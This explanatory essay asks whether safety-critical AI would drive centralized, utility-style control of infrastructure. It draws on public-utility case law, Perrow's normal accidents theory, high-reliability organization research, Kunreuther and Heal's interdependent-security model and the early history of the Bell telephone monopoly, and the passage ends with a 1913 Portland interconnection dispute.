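# Does safety-critical AI push infrastructure toward centralized, utility-like control?

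## What would it mean for AI to come under utility-like control?

Utility-like control of artificial intelligence (AI) would place some AI systems under the kind of law that governs electricity, water and telephone companies. Those companies cannot choose their customers or charge whatever they like, and a public body oversees their prices and reliability. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has spoken of a future in which intelligence is "a utility like electricity or water". The law professor Ganesh Sitaraman quotes this remark in *AI as a Public Utility* (2026) and finds the same idea in publications as different as the socialist magazine *Jacobin* and the news agency Reuters.

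Most legal scholars who favor utility-like control worry about market power, because a few companies supply something that everyone else needs. Another argument is based on safety. If AI comes to steer cars, balance power grids and route aircraft, a fault in one part of a connected system could hurt people throughout it. On this view, someone has to control the whole system, and whoever does will end up looking much like a utility.

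### Danger and coupling

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or stop an essential service. Car brakes, railway signals and the controls that dose chlorine into drinking water are all safety-critical. A program that recommends films is not, even if it is often wrong. Whether a technology is safety-critical depends mainly on how it is used. An image-recognition model that sorts holiday photographs becomes safety-critical when it is used to detect pedestrians in front of a moving car.

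Many safety-critical systems fail independently. If one car's brakes give out, other cars' brakes still work. In some networks, though, failures can spread because the parts are tightly coupled, with so little slack between them that a disturbance in one reaches the others before anyone can step in. When a power line trips, its load shifts immediately to neighboring lines, which may then trip too. The postal network has more slack, since a sack of mail that misses its train can go on the next one. The safety argument requires both danger and tight coupling, and many dangerous systems are loosely coupled.

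### How a business became a utility

Public-utility regulation is law that puts special duties on providers of essential services, such as serving all comers, charging fair prices and staying reliable. *EU Big Tech Laws* (de Streel, 2026) traces it to common carriage, the duty to carry every customer's traffic on equal terms, which English courts developed in the 17th century and American legislatures expanded into the broader law of public utilities in the early 20th. In *Munn v. State of Illinois*, decided in the 1870s, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Illinois's cap on what Chicago warehouses could charge to store grain, rejecting the owners' objection that the state was taking their property. The Court reasoned that governments had always regulated ferries, cabs, bakers, millers, wharves and inns, and that an owner who puts property to a use that affects the whole community must accept some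 public control of it.

Sitaraman names several features that recur among such businesses. They usually provide inputs to other activities, as a railway does for a farmer with wheat to sell. They tend to sell services, which a customer cannot buy cheaply elsewhere and resell. Competition among them is also limited. The business may be a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several could. The service may grow more valuable as more people join it, or customers may find it too costly to switch. Sometimes the providers have to connect with one another for the service to work, as national postal services do.

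Sitaraman makes clear that the test was one of family resemblance, not a checklist. The court record supports him, though not neatly. In 1923 the U.S. Supreme Court held that judges must decide from the facts of each case whether the public has become "peculiarly dependent" on a business. Nine years later, in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*, the Court considered whether Oklahoma could treat making ice as a public business and refuse licenses to newcomers. Cotton gins had already passed the test there, partly because farmers depended on the local gin much as earlier farmers had depended on the grist mill. The majority ruled that ice did not pass, because making it was an ordinary trade like that of the grocer or the baker and a household could now buy a machine to make its own. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that in Oklahoma's climate ice was as necessary as water or gas, that a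 home refrigerator was still a luxury, and that duplicate ice plants could raise costs for everyone.

The baker is an awkward example for the majority, since bakers were on the list of traditionally regulated trades in *Munn*. Two years after the ice case, the U.S. Supreme Court abandoned the distinction altogether. A grocer in Rochester, New York, named Nebbia had sold two quarts of milk and a five-cent loaf of bread for eighteen cents, the legal minimum for the milk alone. The Court upheld his conviction, declaring that there is "no closed class or category" of businesses open to such control and that a state may fix prices in a trade that is not a monopoly. From then on, it was mainly up to legislatures to decide which businesses to control. Macey and Lakier (2023), in *What Are Networks, Platforms, and Utilities*, therefore suspect that politics determines the boundaries of the field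 as much as economics does. They observe that everyone depends on a network of producers, warehouses and shops for food, yet few people call for supermarkets to become utilities.

Danger does not appear on Sitaraman's list of features. Reliability is among the aims of utility law, and safety is one reason for licensing. Sitaraman and Narechania, in *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, mention the licensing of airline pilots, airlines and nuclear power plants. But licensed airlines still compete, and a state can make a dangerous industry safer by licensing many providers and holding each to the same standard. It can also use laws outside the utility tradition. Cohen (2026), in *Public Utility for What?*, points to the separate body of law that protects critical infrastructure, which is directly concerned with the resilience of systems that support social and economic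 life. To draw on the utility tradition, the safety argument therefore has to show that danger in a network leads to a lack of competition, the problem utility law was mostly built to handle.

### The tools, and the bargain behind them

The duty to serve obliges a utility to take on any customer in its territory who pays the standard charge. Common carriage forbids it to favor some customers over others, and reliability duties make it keep the service running, for instance by holding spare capacity. Price control takes more machinery. American commissions still rely mainly on a method called rate-of-return regulation, which *Economic Regulation of Utility Infrastructure* (2024) describes as a review of whether investments were prudent, along with prices, profits and performance. In simplified form:

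allowed revenue = operating costs + (allowed rate of return × approved investment)

Suppose a water company has $100 million invested in approved pipes and pumps, spends $20 million a year on running them, and is allowed an 8 percent return on that investment. The commission then sets prices to bring in $28 million a year. This method protects customers from monopoly prices and investors from ruinous losses. It also gives the company a reason to build more than it needs, because profit grows with approved investment. Britain and other countries have tried capping prices instead.

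Other tools change the structure of the industry. Structural separation keeps a company out of a neighboring line of business. For example, it can bar a railway from owning coal mines that compete for space on its trains. Sitaraman and Narechania consider it easier to enforce than a rule against favoritism, because an inspector only has to check whether the company is in the forbidden business. Interface standards are published technical rules that let equipment from different makers connect safely, so that rivals can share a network. Interoperability rules can require companies to connect like this or to cooperate in other ways. American telephone companies, for example, must let customers keep their numbers when they switch to a competitor.

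Licensed entry is the tool closest to central control, because a regulator can use it to keep competitors out. The usual defense is that it protects service to customers who are expensive to reach. If a company must charge urban and rural customers the same price, a newcomer can serve only the city, charge less, and deprive the company of the profits that paid for its rural lines. Macey and Lakier answer that regulators have found ways to pay for such service without a monopoly. Many electricity regulators name one company the "provider of last resort", which must supply customers whose own retailer goes bankrupt, and its competitors pay a surcharge toward the cost.

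When regulators do keep rivals out, the result is a regulated monopoly, a single provider that is protected from competition and supervised by a public body in return. A town's water company, for example, has one set of pipes and a commission that approves its rates. American regulators often call this exchange a "regulatory compact", and NARUC's *History of Utility Regulation and Regulatory Agencies*, from the national association of state utility commissioners, presents it in those terms. The Harvard Environmental Policy Initiative's *Utility Regulation Should not Be Characterized as a “Regulatory Compact”* (2016) urged the U.S. Department of Energy to drop the phrase. The wording matters because a company that believes it has struck a bargain may treat its monopoly as something the public owes it. Companies also had their own reasons to want the arrangement. In 1898, when cities were threatening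 to take over electricity supply, Samuel Insull, the president of Chicago Edison, was campaigning for regulation together with exclusive territories.

The regulated monopoly is no longer the standard form of utility law. According to de Streel, regulation in the United States has moved since the late 1970s from accepting monopoly toward opening markets, and the European Union took the newer approach from the start when it liberalized its telephone, energy and rail industries. Regulators now tend to make the owner of a bottleneck, such as the wires or the track, give competitors access to it. Utility law could therefore expose an AI company to more competition.

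### Five things that can be centralized

"Centralized control" is a loose phrase, and much of the disagreement about AI comes from people meaning different things by it. At least five things can be gathered into one place, each without the others:

- Operation: one body coordinates the network in real time. Such a system operator may or may not own the equipment.
- Ownership: one company or government holds the equipment.
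- Rule-making: one body writes the rules that every participant follows. It may be a government agency or a self-regulatory organization, an industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for its members, usually under an agency's eye.
- Duties to customers: the law imposes a common set of obligations, such as the duty to serve, on whoever provides the service.
- State command: the government can order the network to do particular things, or take it over.

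New Jersey's electricity system centralizes customer protection and rule-making for local service, but not ownership or operation. According to the state's Board of Public Utilities (NJBPU), New Jersey deregulated power generation in 1999, and customers have since been able to shop for a supplier. The local utilities kept their monopoly over delivery, so the Board still regulates them. It also oversees a yearly auction that buys power for customers who prefer not to shop. Ownership is spread over several utilities and many generating companies, which the Board supervises but does not run. The monopoly is limited to delivery, which fits McNish's (2025) more general argument in *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem* that lawyers should look for natural monopoly in a particular asset or service, not in a whole firm.

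### The argument as a chain

With these terms in place, the argument from safety to utility-like control has four links:

1. Safety-critical AI is tightly coupled.
2. A tightly coupled system needs one coordinator.
3. The coordinator becomes a monopoly.
4. The state regulates the monopoly or takes it over.

Engineering evidence can test the claim about coupling by showing how quickly a fault in one AI system reaches others and whether people have time to intervene. An AI tool that reads X-rays in one hospital is safety-critical, but its mistakes may stay in that hospital. If a thousand driverless cars take instructions from one server, a fault in that server could affect them all. Judging whether tight coupling calls for a single coordinator requires theories of accidents and organizations, as well as comparisons between networks with one controller and networks whose many operators follow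 shared standards.

The distinction between the five kinds of centralization matters most at the step from coordinator to monopoly, since a body can direct traffic on a network without owning any of it. The best evidence on this step is the histories of the telephone, the grid and air traffic control, along with the costs of building and running AI. Evidence on the last step comes from law and politics. Sitaraman has argued elsewhere that utility-style regulation "may be inevitable in many sectors", though he reasons from market structure and not from accidents. But in *Nebbia*, milk came under price control without a monopoly, so a regulated AI industry would not by itself show that the earlier steps had occurred. McNish notes that Americans have identified no new technology as a natural monopoly since the 1930s, even though the jet airliner and the internet arrived in that period. This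 is harder to reconcile with the argument. He blames an outdated concept more than a shortage of candidates, but a strong tendency toward monopoly should have produced more recognized cases.

The whole argument is also less likely to hold than any one of its steps. If each of the four steps held in four cases out of five, given the steps before it, all four would hold in about two out of five (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). Even if a step failed, high costs or military rivalry could still concentrate control for reasons that have little to do with coupling.

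### AI inside infrastructure, and AI as infrastructure

The chain applies differently to AI that runs infrastructure and to AI models that are becoming infrastructure. Power companies already use AI to predict outages, among other tasks. In September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission required the state's utilities to report on their AI operations twice a year, a step that The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) calls one of the first of its kind in the country. Because the commission already supervised these companies, it could require the reports without deciding whether AI is a utility. In such a case the links about monopoly and regulation describe what happened to the power grid generations ago, and AI is being added to a network whose control the state has largely settled.

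A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has no such history. Other businesses build on it as they build on electricity, which is the sense in which Altman calls intelligence a utility. It also depends on other services. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing (the rented data centers on which AI runs), models, and the applications people use. A legislature could put utility duties on any of these layers without putting them on the others.

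The two cases overlap when a power company's outage software runs on a rented model. Sitaraman and Narechania warn that if only one firm offers a model, a fault in it could spread errors widely, with catastrophic results in an emergency. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, one fault that disables several supposedly independent parts at once. Two hospitals with no direct connection could fail on the same morning because they bought from the same supplier. That is a form of coupling, but it gives little support to the next step in the chain, because a single coordinator that ran everything on the same model would leave the hospitals just as exposed.

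## Why would a tightly coupled system need a single controller?

Two separate lines of research support the idea that a tightly coupled system needs a single coordinator. Sociologists and engineers who study accidents examine who should give orders when something goes wrong, while economists ask who will pay for protection beforehand when each firm's safety depends partly on what other firms do.

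### Complexity and coupling

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lost about a third of its cooling water, and more than half of its core melted. According to Ohio University's *Book Review Normal Accidents*, the trouble began when two pumps stopped, probably because about a cup of leaked water had set off a false signal. Emergency pumps started, but valves that workers had closed during maintenance two days earlier blocked the water, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have revealed the mistake. Then a relief valve opened to lower the pressure and stuck open. A control panel light suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only that the command to close had been sent. All of this happened within thirteen seconds. The relief valve stayed open for 140 minutes. Meanwhile, the operators followed their training and cut back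 the emergency water that the core needed.

The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote a position paper on the accident and then a book, *Normal Accidents* (1984). He called such accidents "normal" because he thought certain systems were bound to have them eventually, however rarely and however hard everyone tried to prevent them. Perrow points out in *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia entry on the theory, that the operators could easily have handled any one of the four failures alone, but not the combination, which nobody had foreseen.

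Perrow traced this vulnerability to two properties. One is interactive complexity, where parts affect each other in ways that designers and operators did not foresee. For example, if a chemical plant uses waste heat from one step to warm another, a fault in the first step can cause a puzzling reading somewhere else. Perrow called the opposite kind of system linear. An assembly line is linear because a breakdown at one station predictably holds up the stations after it.

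The other property is tight coupling. Perrow associated it with a lack of slack, steps that have to happen in a fixed order, and only one way to reach the goal. In a tightly coupled system, the only spare parts and backups available are those the designers planned for, whereas people running a loosely coupled system can often improvise.

A system can have either property without the other. A dam is tightly coupled, since a break in one part quickly brings down others, but engineers understand well how it fails. A university is complex and loosely coupled. Its departments affect each other in all sorts of unplanned ways, yet another teacher can stand in for one who is ill and a dean can take back a bad decision. Perrow placed a range of systems on a chart with these two dimensions, and his theory implies a different answer for each corner:

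| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, power grids, railways: central control fits | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft: the demands conflict |
| **Loose coupling** | Post offices, most manufacturing: neither demand is pressing | Universities, research firms: local control fits |

### Why the two properties pull in opposite directions

Perrow argues that tightly coupled systems need central authority because events move quickly along a fixed path and only the people at the top can see the state of the whole system. Suppose two signalmen at opposite ends of a single-track railway each decide for themselves when to let a train through. Each may choose sensibly given what he can see, and the trains may still collide. A dispatcher who can see both trains can prevent that. Because the railway is also linear, engineers can work out most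 of the right responses in advance, and the signalmen only have to carry them out promptly.

Complexity, by contrast, calls for decentralized control. When several small failures combine in a way that no procedure covers, the people working closest to the equipment have the best chance of understanding the problem, and they need the freedom to act on what they find. A nuclear plant therefore needs operators who follow orders immediately but also think for themselves. Perrow considered it difficult, and perhaps impossible, to build an organization that was both centralized and decentralized. He found that the managers of risky systems usually erred toward centralization, though he granted that a quick response from the center had advantages.

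His theory therefore supports a single controller most clearly where people understand how the parts interact, as they would with an AI program that opens a dam's gates according to rules that engineers can check. AI agents that respond to one another in unplanned ways would resemble the nuclear plant, for which the theory gives as much reason to worry about a single controller as to want one.

A central AI system that read every sensor at once might ease the conflict, though it probably wouldn't remove it. It might combine the overview of the people at the top with the detailed knowledge of the people on the spot, and could well help when too much information arrives too fast. It would have helped less at Three Mile Island, where the valve light was misleading and no instrument directly measured the water level in the reactor. A computer reading the same panel would have received the same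 misleading data. It might have detected sooner that the readings were inconsistent, but only if its designers had given it a good enough model of the plant, and the accident happened because nobody had one.

"Central control" also covers two different arrangements in this argument. One is centralized operation, in which the dispatcher gives orders in real time. The other is centralized rule-making, as in Ohio University's account of the nuclear plant, where engineers write standard procedures beforehand and operators follow them. Neither arrangement requires a single owner. For example, a hundred separately owned plants could all follow the same procedures.

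Perrow himself wanted to divide dangerous systems rather than hand them to a single controller. *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity* (Perrow, 1999) proposes breaking them into units connected by monitored links, even though this would make them less efficient. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) describes the same principle in American banking. After the Great Depression, the law separated commercial and investment banks, which gave the financial system some of the barriers he favored, but in 1999 it allowed them to combine again. He thought society should abandon any system that could cause a catastrophe and could not be divided, and he included nuclear power among these.

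Perrow also came to think that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had feared. When the year 2000 arrived, some computers that stored years as two digits failed, as experts had warned. Cash machines, traffic lights and many power plants had problems, but the failures stayed local and did not combine. Years of repair work had already removed many of the faults, so this was not a pure test of coupling. Still, Perrow concluded that his theory applied best to single systems, such as one plant or one aircraft. These systems may be only loosely connected to each other, so a plant can need a single control room even if the whole industry does not.

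### Organizations that shift authority

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, thought Perrow was too pessimistic. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, dates the start of their work to the mid-1980s. She, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin looked for organizations that did dangerous work under time pressure and rarely had serious accidents, which they called "high-reliability organizations". They studied American air traffic control, power grid management, and flight operations on aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a short, crowded deck.

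*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) found that daily work on an aircraft carrier was flexible and adaptable, even though the ship had a steep hierarchy of ranks and far stronger means of enforcing orders than any civilian employer has. This surprised the researchers, who had expected a centrally commanded crew that ran the ship by the book, with constant formal orders and salutes. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, by Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, recounts a later report by La Porte and another colleague that even the lowest-ranking sailor could call off a landing. A sailor who noticed a problem was responsible for it until it was solved or until someone better able to solve it took over.

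On this account, the chain of command stays in place, but in a crisis decisions pass to whoever has the relevant knowledge. If every member of the crew has practiced the same responses many times, people acting separately will still make compatible decisions without waiting for instructions. If the researchers were right, one organization can meet both of Perrow's demands at different moments, and a network of separate organizations might too if they trained their people to a common standard.

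### What the examples leave out

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and her colleagues doubt that these organizations faced Perrow's problem. They argue that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled, by dividing the sky into sectors, limiting how the sectors affect each other, and keeping enough distance between aircraft for controllers to correct their mistakes. Perrow had said something similar about separation rules. Aircraft carriers also had slack, at least in peacetime, because they could delay flights or send aircraft elsewhere. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) conclude that the good records of these relatively simple, loosely coupled systems support Perrow, if anything. They add that the Berkeley researchers themselves described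 organizations with nearly complete technical knowledge of their work, which is hard to reconcile with interactive complexity.

This weakens the case for moving authority to the front line, and the details of the carrier example weaken it further. The sailor who calls off a landing can make only one decision, and it moves the aircraft toward safety, usually in fairly empty sky. At a busy airport, abandoning a landing may be right for that aircraft but endanger another. Leveson and colleagues mention near misses in which a pilot abandoned a landing and came too close to a plane taking off on a crossing runway. The pilot could not have known enough to avoid this. Someone with a view of the whole airport had to change the procedures, redistribute the traffic or build another runway.

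They make the same point with the ferry disaster at Zeebrugge, in Belgium. Different people had made the decisions about the ship's design, the harbor, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable, without knowing how their choices would interact. Each decision could look reasonable to the person who made it. The same thing can happen within a machine, as it did with the Mars Polar Lander, an American spacecraft. Its legs produced a brief, normal signal as they unfolded. The software engineers had been told that such a signal would mean the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines too early. The craft crashed even though the legs, the software and the engines all worked as specified.

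Leveson's group concludes that safety is a property of the whole system and that somebody has to manage it at that level. This is probably the best support for central authority in the accident literature, because it applies to complex systems as well as simple ones. But that authority could be a designer or a standards body that limits how the parts affect each other and then leaves their operators to act on their own. The group also recommends decoupling, so that local decisions no longer affect the whole system.

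Their criticisms of Perrow himself vary in strength. They note that some of the industries he considered most dangerous have good safety records, while mining, which he rated as loosely coupled, has a bad one. The mining example is a weak objection, because Perrow attributed mining accidents to ordinary breakdowns and never claimed that his theory covered them. Commercial aviation's good record is harder to reconcile with his theory, although he did say that the accidents it describes would be rare.

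Their objection to classifying whole industries is stronger. Spacecraft designers, for instance, often choose cautious, loosely coupled designs, although Perrow classed space missions as tightly coupled. Perrow admitted in his book that he may have judged some systems' coupling partly by their accident rates, which would make the theory circular. His own example of Canadian reactors, reportedly safer and less efficient than American ones, also suggests that coupling depends on design. So nobody can settle whether "AI" in general is tightly coupled. A fleet of driverless cars that stop safely when they lose contact with a server is less tightly coupled than a fleet that cannot drive without it, even if both use the same model.

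### When safety depends on the neighbors

The economic argument, which doesn't depend on surprising interactions, starts from the fact that a firm can pay for its own protection and still suffer from a neighbor's failure. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, introduce it with airline baggage. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. Someone had checked in the bag containing the bomb at Malta, and it reached the flight in London by way of Frankfurt. Neither Frankfurt nor Heathrow inspected it. An airline that screened every bag at its own counters would still have been exposed to bags checked in elsewhere.

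In the simplest version of the model, two identical airlines each decide whether to install a screening system. Screening costs *c* per trip. Without it, a bomb from the airline's own counters explodes on its plane with probability *p*. If the other airline does not screen, a bomb arrives in a transferred bag with probability *q*. An explosion causes a loss *L*, and a second bomb adds no damage. Screening stops every bomb at the airline's own counters, but the airline has no time to check transferred bags.

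Take *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.2, *L* = 1,000 and *c* = 90. The probabilities are absurdly high for real flights, but they keep the arithmetic simple. One airline's expected cost is then:

| | The other airline screens | The other airline does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| **This airline screens** | *c* = 90 | *c* + *qL* = 290 |
| **This airline does not screen** | *pL* = 100 | *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL* = 280 |

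If the other airline screens, screening is worthwhile because the equipment costs 90 and prevents an average loss of 100. If the other airline does not screen, the equipment works equally well but saves only 80 on average, because one time in five a transferred bomb would have destroyed the plane anyway. Screening then raises the airline's total cost from 280 to 290.

In general, if its neighbor screens, an airline will screen when *c* is below *pL*. If its neighbor does not screen, it will screen only when *c* is below *p*(1 − *q*)*L*. When the cost is between these two amounts, here 80 and 100, it is stable for either both airlines to screen or neither to. Economists call each of these outcomes a Nash equilibrium because neither airline can gain by changing its own choice alone. Both airlines would much rather pay 90 than 280, but if each expects the other not to screen, neither will, and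 each will pay 280.

If screening cost 150, an airline would refuse to pay for it even when its neighbor screened, since going without would cost only 100. Yet both would be better off if both screened, at 150 each instead of 280. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating whatever the other does. In the earlier case, reassurance is enough, because an airline that trusts its neighbor to screen wants to screen too, but here something has to stop each airline from skipping screening at the other's expense.

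The incentive to protect a computer can weaken as its network grows, because a virus can infect every machine it reaches. Suppose a computer has a 20 percent chance of infection from outside and a 10 percent chance of catching a virus from each unprotected machine on its network, and an infection costs 1,000. If all the other machines were protected, the owner would pay up to 200 for protection. If none were, Kunreuther and Heal's formula puts the limit at about 77 in a network of ten machines and about 1 in a network of fifty. Adding more airlines does not weaken the incentive to screen bags for bombs, because a bomb in a bag can destroy only one plane. Malicious instructions that spread from one AI system to another would be more like the virus.

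### Getting everyone to invest

When screening costs 90, a fine of only slightly more than 10 for failing to screen would make screening the cheaper choice whatever the other airline did. Both would screen, and neither would pay the fine. A subsidy of the same size would have the same effect, but someone would have to pay it. A government could also require screening, which would leave each airline 190 better off than if neither screened. When screening costs 150, the fine has to be more than 70. A regulator with stronger powers could impose that fine while the airlines remained separate companies.

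Liability law could work too. If an airline had to pay for the damage its bags did to others, it would consider the whole risk and, in this example, be willing to spend up to 300 on screening. But it can be hard to prove whose bag caused the damage. After the Lockerbie bombing, forensic experts needed months to find out which bag had held the bomb and where that bag had come from. Kunreuther and Heal suspect that the expense of such disputes is one reason firms usually bear their own losses unless someone has clearly been negligent. A fault that passed through several companies' AI systems might be at least as hard to trace.

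Insurance has a similar weakness when each airline has its own insurer. An insurer that expects the other airline not to screen can offer a discount of only 80 for a screening system that costs 90, so its customer will not buy one. A single insurer covering both airlines could require both to screen and give each a discount of 100.

Airlines could also organize this themselves through their trade body, the International Air Transport Association. It could make screening a condition of membership, and its members could refuse bags from airlines that did not comply. The association might not have to persuade every airline at once. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) works out the smallest group of firms whose decision to invest would lead all the others to follow. In the example with a cost of 90, one airline is enough, provided the other believes it will invest.

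Looser coupling also reduces the problem, by lowering *q*. With the original numbers, once the chance of receiving a neighbor's bomb falls below 10 percent, an airline will pay for screening even if its neighbor never does. The Israeli airline El Al lowered that chance by inspecting the bags that other airlines transferred to it. Ohio University describes a physical version at the DuPont family's early gunpowder mills in the United States. Each mill had thick stone walls on three sides and a thin wooden wall facing the river, so that an explosion blew out over the water and spared the mill next door. An AI company could similarly check what arrives from other companies' systems before acting on it, but a tightly coupled system leaves little time for checking.

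The model assumes that everyone knows the risks and that protection works. Neither was true at Three Mile Island, where nobody knew what to guard against. The model also deals only with decisions made in advance, so it gives a reason to centralize rule-making but doesn't cover who should be in command during an emergency.

Merging the airlines would also solve the problem. A single owner would install screening on both airlines, because that would cost 180, compared with 560 for screening on neither. But the model can't show whether a merger would be a good idea, because it leaves out factors such as the higher prices a monopoly might charge and the savings from running one airline instead of two. Kunreuther and Heal instead mention a monopoly insurer, which could cover all the competing airlines without operating any of them.

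## Did the telephone network need one regulated company?

For most of the 20th century, one regulated company, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), dominated telephone service in the United States. It ran the long-distance lines, controlled the local companies in most large cities and made its own equipment. Together these businesses formed the Bell System. Its managers argued that a telephone network works properly only if one organization is responsible for all of it. The American case is a good test of that argument because the country had competing telephone companies before and after the monopoly.

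### Two telephones on one desk

Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894. Until then, the company earned an average return of 46 percent on its investment, according to Thierer's *Unnatural Monopoly* (1994). Shortly after 1900 it had more than 3,000 competitors, and by 1906 its return had fallen to 8 percent. The United States had 285,400 telephones at the end of 1894 and about 6.1 million at the end of 1907, according to the Federal Communications Commission's *Statistics of the Communications Industry in the United States* (1958).

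Much of the growth came in places Bell had neglected. *Universal Service* (Mueller 1997) describes how the newcomers, known as independents, built exchanges (the local switchboards that connect calls) in Midwestern market towns and ran lines out to nearby villages. Bell had concentrated on linking big cities, but a merchant in a small Ohio town mostly wanted to talk to customers a few miles away.

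By 1907 the independents owned about half of all American telephones. Thierer puts their share at 51 percent. Census Bureau growth rates, printed in the newspaper article *Telephone Increase Shown in Report*, imply about 49 percent, and the Purple Motes blog post *early U.S. telephone competition* gives an even split at the start of 1908. But some independents had connected their lines to Bell's. Mueller's table for 1907 lists 2.28 million telephones outside the Bell network and 3.96 million inside it, so the rival network had a much smaller share of telephones than the independents owned.

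Where Bell and the independent companies competed, they usually did not connect their networks. A customer of one company could not call a customer of the other, and about 13 percent of subscribers, mostly businesses, had a telephone from each. From 1902 to 1910, more than 55 percent of cities with over 5,000 people had two unconnected systems. Mueller shows that until about 1910 the independents were no keener to connect than Bell was, though many histories blame Bell for refusing. Each side was selling access to its own subscribers. In 1907 a Bell company in Missouri asked the state's legislators to imagine forcing an exchange with 6,000 subscribers to connect with a rival that had 1,000. The rival's customers would be able to call seven times as many people, at no expense to the rival.

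Bell and its independent rivals could not reach each other's subscribers, so each had to sign up its own. Mueller argues that this competition did more than the later monopoly to spread the telephone across the country. The independents often cited Indianapolis, where a business paid $72 a year in 1898 to reach 2,286 other subscribers. After a second company arrived, a business could reach 21,000 by paying $94 a year for both services.

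AT&T denied that competition had lowered prices and spread telephone use. In 1909 it published a chart showing that revenue per telephone had fallen, and telephone use had grown, about as fast in cities with only Bell service as in comparable cities with two companies. Purple Motes objects that the chart followed a fixed group of cities, which must already have had telephones in 1894, and so left out the places that competition had newly connected. Mueller notes that city governments bargained for lower rates by threatening to license a second company, so competition may have lowered prices even in cities with only Bell service.

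### Vail's bargain

Theodore Vail returned to AT&T as president in 1907 and gave it the slogan "One System, One Policy, Universal Service". Mueller shows that Vail used "universal service" to mean only that anyone with a telephone should be able to call anyone else with one. Later generations took the phrase to mean affordable telephones for everyone.

Vail based his case on what economists now call a network effect, the gain in value to each user when more people join. He wrote that a telephone with nothing at the other end of the line was not even a toy. People sometimes need to reach a stranger they never expected to call, so a company with half the subscribers cannot offer a full substitute for a complete system. He added that separate systems, however well built, could not provide this service unless they were under common control.

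Vail also saw that the public would not accept such a monopoly without supervision. AT&T had long resisted regulation, but he now welcomed it, as some AI companies have since done. In an annual report quoted in *Control and Publicity for Public Service Corporations*, a newspaper article of the time, he said that public regulation had "come to stay" and was "inconsistent with effective competition". AT&T would accept public oversight of its prices and service in return for relief from its rivals.

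From 1907, Vail let independents that did not compete with Bell connect their exchanges to its lines and keep their own telephones, provided that the equipment was good enough. But he told his managers to keep control of the lines between exchanges, and he bought up many of the independents that did compete.

Those purchases brought antitrust lawsuits and demands that the government take over the long-distance lines. In December 1913 an AT&T vice president, Nathan Kingsbury, offered the Justice Department three promises, known as the Kingsbury Commitment. AT&T would sell its controlling stake in the telegraph company Western Union, stop buying competing telephone companies, and let independents use its long-distance lines. Mueller thinks the last promise was nearly worthless. It applied only to exchanges more than fifty miles apart, and 95 percent of calls were shorter than that. The independent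 had to pay ten cents a call on top of the normal charge, and Bell's customers could not call back.

The ban on purchases slowed AT&T down, but it soon weakened. The Justice Department let Bell and independent companies exchange territories, with each taking over a different city. Each ended up with about as many telephones as before and no local competitor. In many of these cases the independent wanted to sell, and local voters had approved the merger.

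On August 1, 1918, during the First World War, the federal government took control of the telephone industry for a year, though Vail went on managing the telephones. Thierer reports that the government approved rate increases worth about $50 million, of which AT&T received $42 million. It also set standard long-distance rates based on average costs, so callers in big cities helped pay for rural service. In 1921 the Willis-Graham Act exempted mergers between competing telephone companies from antitrust law if a federal commission approved them. The Communications Act of 1934 created the FCC and required companies to get its permission before building new interstate lines.

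The U.S. telephone network had thousands of owners, each usually with a monopoly in its own territory, and a caller could reach the whole country through it. According to Time magazine, the independent companies' association had 7,000 member companies when the country had about 20 million telephones, a total reached in 1929. These companies ran about a fifth of the telephones, mostly in small towns.

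### Three explanations

Production costs alone are a poor explanation of the early telephone monopoly. Economics textbooks long used the telephone as their standard example of a natural monopoly. Two companies that string wires down the same street spend twice as much on poles and cable as one would, and a newcomer has to spend heavily before it can sign up its first customer. Yet thousands of newcomers did enter. Larger exchanges also needed far more switching capacity, since an exchange with *n* subscribers has to be able to make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 different connections, which is 4,950 for a hundred subscribers and 499,500 for a thousand. With the switchboards of the time, Mueller explains, a larger exchange generally cost more per subscriber, and state commissions often allowed companies to raise their rates as they grew.

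Thierer, of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, blames government for the telephone monopoly. State commissions refused to let companies build lines where another company already operated. By 1922, 40 of the 48 states regulated telephone rates, and many kept rural rates artificially low, so a newcomer could rarely undercut the existing company there. Regulators also found it easier to pursue social goals through one large company than through many small ones.

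The chronology only partly supports Thierer's argument. Bell's share of telephones rose from about 51 percent in 1907 to 58 percent in 1912, before the Kingsbury Commitment and federal control. Mueller reports that bills to prevent competition or permit mergers failed in Wisconsin, Illinois and Ohio in 1909 and 1910. The 1934 Act came too late to create the monopoly, and less than 2 percent of telephone traffic crossed state lines at the time. Thierer's argument better explains why the monopoly lasted so long.

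Mueller attributes the mergers to people being tired of having two telephones. Subscribers wanted to be able to call everyone, and officials who had the legal power to stop the mergers chose to allow them. In his account, customers saved by needing one subscription instead of two, even if the company's costs did not fall. This explanation fits the local votes for mergers better than either of the others.

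But people could want one network without wanting one company, as a dispute in Portland, Oregon, shows. In 1913 the Hotel Oregon had telephones from the independent company in its 400 rooms and 45 Bell telephones in its public areas. A guest who wanted to call a Bell subscriber had to walk down to the lobby. The two switchboards stood in the same room, and the independent was willing to connect them, but Bell refused. The state's railroad commission ordered the companies to connect the switchboards and charge three and a half cents for each transferred call.

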